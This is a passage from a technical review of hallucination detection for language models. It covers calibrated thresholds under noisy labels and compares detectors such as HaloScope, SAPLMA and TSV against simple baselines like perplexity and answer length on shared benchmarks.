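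The hallucination experiment used a version of the method without topic labels. For each new question, it keeps the calibration examples with the most similar embeddings, gives the closest ones more weight, and sets the threshold at a weighted quantile of their scores. The calibration set had 1,638 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from the mathematics set GSM8K. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered them, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and only the hallucinated ones were used to set the threshold. Across 100 test mixes, average recall was close to the target with or without the weights, but recall varied less between mixes with the weights.

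This version has no proof of its guarantee, and it is again vulnerable to label noise when the errors are concentrated in one subject. If GPT-4o wrongly marked many correct mathematics answers as hallucinations, these errors would make up a small share of the whole calibration set but a larger share of the examples used for a mathematics question. The threshold for mathematics would then fall, causing more false alarms. Using fewer examples per question also makes each threshold less precise.

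### Limiting the share of false claims

Conformal risk control extends the yes-or-no error to the average of any loss between 0 and 1. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses it to filter image descriptions. The method splits each description into single claims and asks the vision-language model that wrote it whether each claim is true. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so high scores here indicate faithful claims. Claims that score below a threshold are deleted. The loss is the share of false claims among those that remain, or zero if none remain.

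The threshold is the lowest one whose average loss on the calibration data, plus a margin for sampling error, stays below the target. With 400 calibration pictures and 90% confidence, the margin is about 5.4 percentage points, so a 10% target allows an observed average of 4.6%. Because the method searches through as many as 20,000 thresholds, it formally guarantees a limit of 17%, not 10%.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then flipped calibration labels at random, for descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters.

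| Labels flipped | False claims on test data | Descriptions left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

As in the threshold example, the system lowers the guaranteed error by deleting nearly everything. With 15% of labels flipped, even a selection containing only true claims would appear to be 15% false. Empty descriptions count as zero error, so the observed average can drop to 4.6% only if at least 69% of descriptions are empty.

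If the flip rate is known, a developer can raise the target to account for it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, estimates a judge's true and false positive rates from a small set with clean labels. It then converts the limit with the linear formula for class-dependent flips. With 15% random flips, a 10% limit among descriptions that keep some claims becomes 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 22%.

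Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that labeling errors in one direction can break the guarantee. If a judge accepts half of all false claims and never rejects a true one, then when it labels 10% of claims false, 20% actually are. The calibration labels in their study came from language models. On one sample of 372 claims, GPT-5.4 agreed with a human annotator 86% of the time, so such a bias is possible.

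### Correcting for a known noise rate

Most corrections for noisy labels concern classifiers that return a set of possible classes and guarantee that it contains the right one, for example, 90% of the time. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, assumes that a known share ε of calibration labels have been replaced by random classes. At any threshold,

observed coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × coverage of random labels

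Coverage is the share of labels inside their sets. For random labels, it equals the average set size divided by the number of classes. The developer can therefore solve the equation for true coverage and search for the threshold that gives 90%. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) similarly estimates how far coverage exceeds the target and adjusts the target accordingly.

The audit-based correction of false positive rates does the same kind of subtraction for a contaminated set of faithful outputs, with γ as the share of wrong labels. In the example with 20% contamination, about 13% of the reference scores (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.44) exceed the right threshold of 1.64. But estimating recall at each threshold requires a sample of confirmed hallucinations, whereas calculating the coverage of random labels requires no extra data.

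The correction is sensitive to γ. The next table shows what happens when the true contamination is 20% but the developer assumes another value.

| Assumed contamination | Threshold | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 1.0% | 21% |
| 10% | 2.05 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 20% | 1.64 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 30% | 1.16 | 12.3% | 63% |

Underestimating contamination lowers recall but keeps false alarms within the limit, while overestimating it pushes them over the limit because the correction subtracts hallucinations that are not there. Penso tested wrong noise rates for temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's stated confidence, and found that a wide range of values around the true rate still helped. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm target is more sensitive to a wrong rate, since a small error in the subtraction is large compared with 5%.

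Sampling error adds to the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the error in coverage that grows with the noise rate. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, the bound is 4.3 percentage points without noise, 6.4 points when random classes replace 20% of labels, and 10 points at 40%. Reducing the bound to one point at 20% noise would take about 41,500 examples.

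In their application, the noise rate is known because users randomise their own labels for privacy, with a probability set by the software, whereas nobody sets the error rate of an LLM judge. Penso's experiments with medical images estimated noise rates while training a classifier on the noisy labels. This worked on fairly balanced data but failed on chest X-rays with one dominant class, and hallucination data are often unbalanced too.

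An audit is the safer way to estimate the share of hallucinations in the reference outputs. If people check 100 outputs and find 20 hallucinations, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. A developer who wants to stay within the false-alarm limit should use the lower end. If the true share is 20%, assuming 13% would keep false alarms at about 2.6% and raise recall from 21% to 33%.

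## Comparison with simple confidence baselines

Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that ranks outputs poorly, so before adopting a weakly supervised detector, a developer needs to know whether it ranks outputs better than a simple confidence score, such as perplexity or the model's own rating of its answer. Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it does. But in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, perplexity beat both HaloScope and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on question answering with all four main models.

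### What a fair comparison needs

AUROC values from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the model and dataset have the same names. Li and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* both evaluate detectors on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy in the first study (AUROC 0.910 versus 0.709) but lower in the second (0.789 versus 0.832). The studies used different prompts and code, and the first drew five extra answers per question while the second drew ten. A fair comparison therefore requires running every detector on the same outputs with the same test labels.

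A fair comparison also has to account for the labels each method uses, including those used for tuning. A probe trained on thousands of labelled answers should beat perplexity, which needs none, so beating it shows that labels help, but not that the probe uses them well. If HaloScope uses 100 labelled questions to choose its layer, the baseline should get the same 100 to choose between perplexity, self-evaluation and answer length, and to determine whether high values of each score indicate hallucinations or faithful answers.

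Finally, the comparison has to include any extra answers, model calls and training that each method requires. A method that generates ten answers per question may rank outputs slightly better than perplexity and still be a poor choice for a busy service.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues released the OpenHalDet benchmark in June 2026. Its 17 datasets cover tasks including question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and tool calls. The four main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. All 16 detectors score the same answers, and those that need several answers to the same prompt share the same five. For each dataset, 60% of the answers are for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

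The table gives AUROC for two simple scores, two methods that learn from unlabelled outputs, and SAPLMA, a probe trained on labels. In the agent task, the model chooses a software tool and writes the call to it.

| Task and model | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | HaloScope | CCS | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.606 | 0.555 | 0.810 |
| Question answering, Qwen3 8B | 0.666 | 0.769 | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.809 |
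| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 0.630 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.638 | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.536 | 0.712 |
| Code, Qwen3 8B | 0.578 | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| Agent task, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.832 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.526 | 0.932 |
| Agent task, Qwen3 8B | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.568 | 0.509 | 0.898 |

The best simple score depends on the model and the task. Perplexity beats self-evaluation on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B but trails it by 0.10 with Qwen3 8B. On the agent task with Llama, perplexity leads by 0.20. HaloScope and CCS each beat perplexity in two of the eight rows, but neither beats self-evaluation in any row. SAPLMA has the highest score in six rows but does worse than self-evaluation, which uses no labels, on mathematics and code with Qwen3 8B.

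Self-evaluation's lead over perplexity on Qwen3 8B comes partly from a tiny test set. On HotpotQA, one of the eight question-answering datasets, this model's AUROC values are all multiples of 1/128. That suggests the test set has only 64 pairs of a hallucinated and a faithful answer, and so at most 65 answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 there and perplexity scored 0.531. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation averages 0.740 and perplexity 0.686, which is about half the original lead.

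Labels helped most where the model was likely to be confidently wrong, at least for the Llama models. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA barely beat perplexity on TriviaQA (0.917 against 0.910) but clearly beat it on TruthfulQA (0.769 against 0.616), whose questions tend to prompt common misconceptions. With Qwen3 14B, however, the gain was larger on TriviaQA (0.09) than on TruthfulQA (0.06).

SAPLMA also has an advantage over perplexity because its probe is trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the test answers. Learning to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's mistakes therefore raises the probe's score.

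### Labels behind methods described as unsupervised

In Li and colleagues' comparison, MIND's AUROC of 0.775 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B is higher than perplexity's. They list MIND as unsupervised, but they trained this version on GPT-4o-mini's correctness labels because MIND's method of making labels from Wikipedia articles did not fit the other tasks. The result is therefore evidence for a supervised probe, not for training without labels. Their semantic entropy probe, which scored 0.810, is also supervised, because they trained it to predict the correctness label instead of semantic entropy, the original target.

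HaloScope and CCS also used labels. HaloScope's number of directions, score sign and cutoff were chosen to maximize AUROC on the training labels. CCS learned without labels, but the training labels then determined which end of its score meant "hallucination".

For the final results, Li and colleagues also chose each score's direction on the test set, so no AUROC falls below 0.5. This inflates the AUROC of weak detectors, especially on small datasets. With Llama 3.2 3B, the test set for the code dataset HumanEval has only 33 answers. Random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 there once results below 0.5 were reversed. The 95% interval for perplexity on this dataset runs from 0.30 to 0.77. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, the interval is only about 0.04 wide, and the choice of direction has little effect.

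### Why HaloScope scored so much lower

On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and CoQA, HaloScope's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.79 in the original experiments with LLaMA-2 7B. Li and colleagues reported 0.595, 0.563 and 0.603 on the same three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of datasets can't explain the drop. Perplexity scored higher than in the original comparison on all three, so the answers did not become harder to rank in general.

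The newer model is also unlikely to be the main reason for HaloScope's drop. Park and colleagues ran HaloScope on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size and measured 0.762 on TriviaQA. However, their labels came from a similarity rule, while the benchmark's came from GPT-4o-mini. When they replaced the rule with GPT-4o labels, their own detector's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell by 0.09, so the labels could account for part of the drop.

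The implementation differs from the original in at least four ways:

- It averages the hidden states of all answer tokens, while the original uses only the last token.
- It reads the final layer by default, while Du and colleagues chose the layer with validation labels.
- It gives the top directions equal weight instead of weighting them by their singular values.
- Its final classifier is a logistic regression, while the original has a small neural network.

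The choice of layer is a likely cause, since the original version did much worse when Du and colleagues summed the scores of all layers instead of choosing one. A shortage of tuning labels is not a plausible cause, since this version used many more than the original. This version also doesn't depend on hallucinations being a minority, because the labels determine the sign of the score.

Some of HaloScope's scores for Llama 3.1 8B may also have been copied by mistake from Llama 3.2 3B. Its AUROCs for the two models match to a hundredth of a percentage point on nine of the 17 datasets, including six of the eight for question answering. This would almost never happen by chance with two models that write different answers. HaloScope's low scores on the Qwen models don't depend on these values. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, it also scored below perplexity on all seven datasets.

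Nobody has tested these explanations separately. An experiment could keep the answers fixed and change the layer, the token averaging, the classifier, and the labels one at a time. So far, the benchmark shows that this version of HaloScope is worse than perplexity on question answering, but not that every version would be.

### Test labels that reward short answers

Many detector papers label test answers by word overlap instead of using an LLM judge. *The Illusion of Progress* compares the two methods on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, asked without supporting text. It uses a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 for word overlap and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

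Word overlap rejects many correct answers because they are long. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was only 7.8% by word overlap, compared with 39.0% according to the judge.

The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no examples. LogDet and eRank measure how widely an answer's hidden states spread.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
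|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length beats every detector when word overlap determines the labels, which shows how closely those labels track length. When the judge provides the labels instead, all the scores fall for Mistral, by 0.05 to 0.26. For Llama, perplexity and both entropy scores rise slightly or moderately, while EigenScore, eRank and length fall. EigenScore probably falls so much because it largely tracks answer length, with a correlation of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

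The paper's most prominent number is a 45.9% drop for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original value. The 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower score.

Adding five worked examples with short answers to the prompt reduced the discrepancy. For Llama, perplexity then averaged about 0.78 under both kinds of label. EigenScore's drop for Mistral shrank from 0.16 to 0.07. Much of the distortion therefore comes from comparing wordy answers with very short references, and prompting for short answers can avoid some of it.

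### How far people agreed with the judge

Three people independently checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). Measured against their consensus, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83 and word overlap had 0.57.

The published precision, recall and kappa values are consistent with a sample of 70 hallucinations and 130 faithful answers. Each method caught 67 of the hallucinations, but the judge wrongly flagged 24 faithful answers and word overlap flagged 100. Word overlap's main weakness is therefore false alarms, although one passage of the paper describes it as missing many hallucinations.

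These error rates do not apply to ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately includes many cases where the two methods disagreed. An appendix wrongly describes all 200 cases as disagreements. If each method caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, they must have agreed on at least 64 of them. The check also covers only one model and one dataset. It supports the judge over word overlap but is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on Llama's answers or on other datasets.

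### Answer length as a baseline

Answer length stays competitive under the judge's labels, though it is not the best score. With worked examples in the prompt, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral, compared with 0.671 and 0.693 for answer length. The average length of ten repeated answers did better than the length of one, at 0.721 and 0.713, but requires as much sampling as semantic entropy. Among scores that need only the finished answer, perplexity was much better than length for Llama (0.784) and worse for Mistral (0.635).

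Refusals may partly explain why answer length helps detect hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than most correct answers. With worked examples, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions but only 95 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and length had a higher AUROC on NQ-Open (0.686 against 0.640). But Mistral refused only 11 TriviaQA questions, and length had its highest AUROC (0.729) there, so wrong answers must also have been longer for other reasons.

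None of the paper's AUROC values is below 0.5, although several are close. The direction of each score may therefore have depended on the test labels, as in OpenHalDet, which would make the weakest scores look slightly better than chance.

### Simple scores and distances across four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores and did not reverse those that fell below chance. They used RAGTruth and three other tasks. PreciseWikiQA asks for short answers to questions based on Wikipedia, and LongWiki asks for long ones. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented names, which the model should say it doesn't know. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the answers to these three tasks, and people labelled RAGTruth.

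The table gives AUROC averaged over Mistral 7B and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
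| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Perplexity beats all three distance-based scores on every task, but it is below chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. Sequence probability does better on both, probably because it rises with length. It leads perplexity by 0.20 and 0.24 on the two tasks where length predicts errors best, and has no lead on LongWiki, where length does not predict errors. Among RAGTruth answers of similar length, sequence probability still has an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, but it is near or below chance for both Llama models, so its signal for those models comes mostly from length.

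Length may also explain why the distances score so far below 0.5. They are computed from the hidden state averaged over all the answer's tokens, and an average over more tokens varies less. Long answers would then lie closer to the centre of the reference set, although on RAGTruth they contain more hallucinations. Reversing the Mahalanobis distance on RAGTruth would give 0.73, higher than any other score in the table, but a developer would need labels to know that it should be reversed. Comparing distances among answers of similar length would test the length explanation.

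LongWiki's labels measure more than hallucination. An answer counts as an error if its quality score is below 0.5, and this score also rises with the number of supported claims, up to 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and so counts as an error.

A score that does well on one task may do badly on another. Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the scores' rankings between settings. The average τ was 0.09 to 0.13 when the task changed and the model stayed the same, and 0.30 to 0.71 when the model changed and the task stayed the same. A developer therefore learns more from testing baselines on the intended task with a different model than from testing the intended model on a different task.

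Scores that take more computation can also rank answers similarly to simpler ones. CocoaMSP multiplies the negative log probability of the answer by the average disagreement among sampled answers. Its ranking of answers correlated at 0.78 or higher with the ranking by sequence probability alone. Compared with sequence probability, its AUROC was slightly higher on PreciseWikiQA (0.73) and LongWiki (0.61) but lower on the other two tasks, and it required sampling ten extra answers per question.

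### What each score costs

Li and colleagues measured running time for 100 answers by Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over four datasets. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, SAPLMA 4.6 and HaloScope 4.8. Stated confidence took 10.9 seconds because the model wrote about three extra tokens per answer. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens, as the prompt let it give an assessment before its verdict. Reading the probability of "True" directly after the prompt would avoid most of this extra time.

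Most methods that need five extra answers took between 434 and 444 seconds. Semantic entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity, yet had a lower AUROC on question answering with this model (0.660 against 0.712). The listed times are not fully consistent, because the 5.1 seconds given for SAR, a related method that needs the same five answers, evidently leaves out the time to generate them.

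The timing runs also suggest that an ordinary probe can do worse than perplexity when labels are scarce. These runs used at most 100 answers per dataset, about 60 of them for training, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.773 for perplexity. With the full training sets for the same four datasets, SAPLMA had 0.725 and perplexity had 0.673. The full sets for this model ranged from about 100 answers on HumanEval to about 5,900 on TriviaQA. The timing results are imprecise because each dataset had only about 20 test answers.

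Running time also excludes labelling. Labelling 5,900 answers with a judge takes 5,900 calls, but only once, whereas self-evaluation takes one call for every answer the system checks.

### Results by type of supervision

Each row of the table compares two methods on one test set. Values are AUROC unless marked otherwise. Differences between rows also reflect different models and labels. The baseline is perplexity for CES and the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). For the other rows, it is the best simple baseline in the comparison.

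| Supervision and test set | Simple baseline | Weakly supervised method | Gap | Labels | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled token entropies; median of 80 experiments | Perplexity, 0.652 | CES, 0.653 | +0.001 | None for either | None for either |
| Reference set; PreciseWikiQA, three models | Sequence probability, 0.71 | Robust density estimation, 0.51 | −0.20 | None for either; 1,000 unchecked answers for the distance | None for either |
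| Unlabelled outputs, labels for tuning; OpenHalDet question answering, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, 0.760 | HaloScope, 0.606 | −0.15 | None; 60% of each dataset for HaloScope | None for either |
| Unlabelled outputs, labels for tuning; OpenHalDet question answering, Qwen3 8B | Self-evaluation, 0.769 | HaloScope, 0.592 | −0.18 | None; 60% of each dataset for HaloScope | One for self-evaluation; none for HaloScope |
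| Few labels and unlabelled outputs; TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, 0.714 | TSV, 0.842 | +0.13 | None; 132 for TSV | None; one further pass over the answer for TSV |
| Stated confidence as pseudo-labels; HELM, accuracy | Step-by-step verdict, 62.1% | IRIS, 68.4% | +6.3 points | None for training either | One reasoning call for each |
| Judge's labels; TRIVIA+, F1 | Few-shot LLM judge, 0.692 | Mistral 7B trained on judge's labels, 0.643 | −0.05 | Three for the judge; automatic labels for Mistral | One judge call; one pass through Mistral |

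The two clear gains, for TSV and IRIS, come from the papers that introduced those methods. Neither method is among the 16 in OpenHalDet, so it is unknown how they would compare with perplexity and self-evaluation on its answers.
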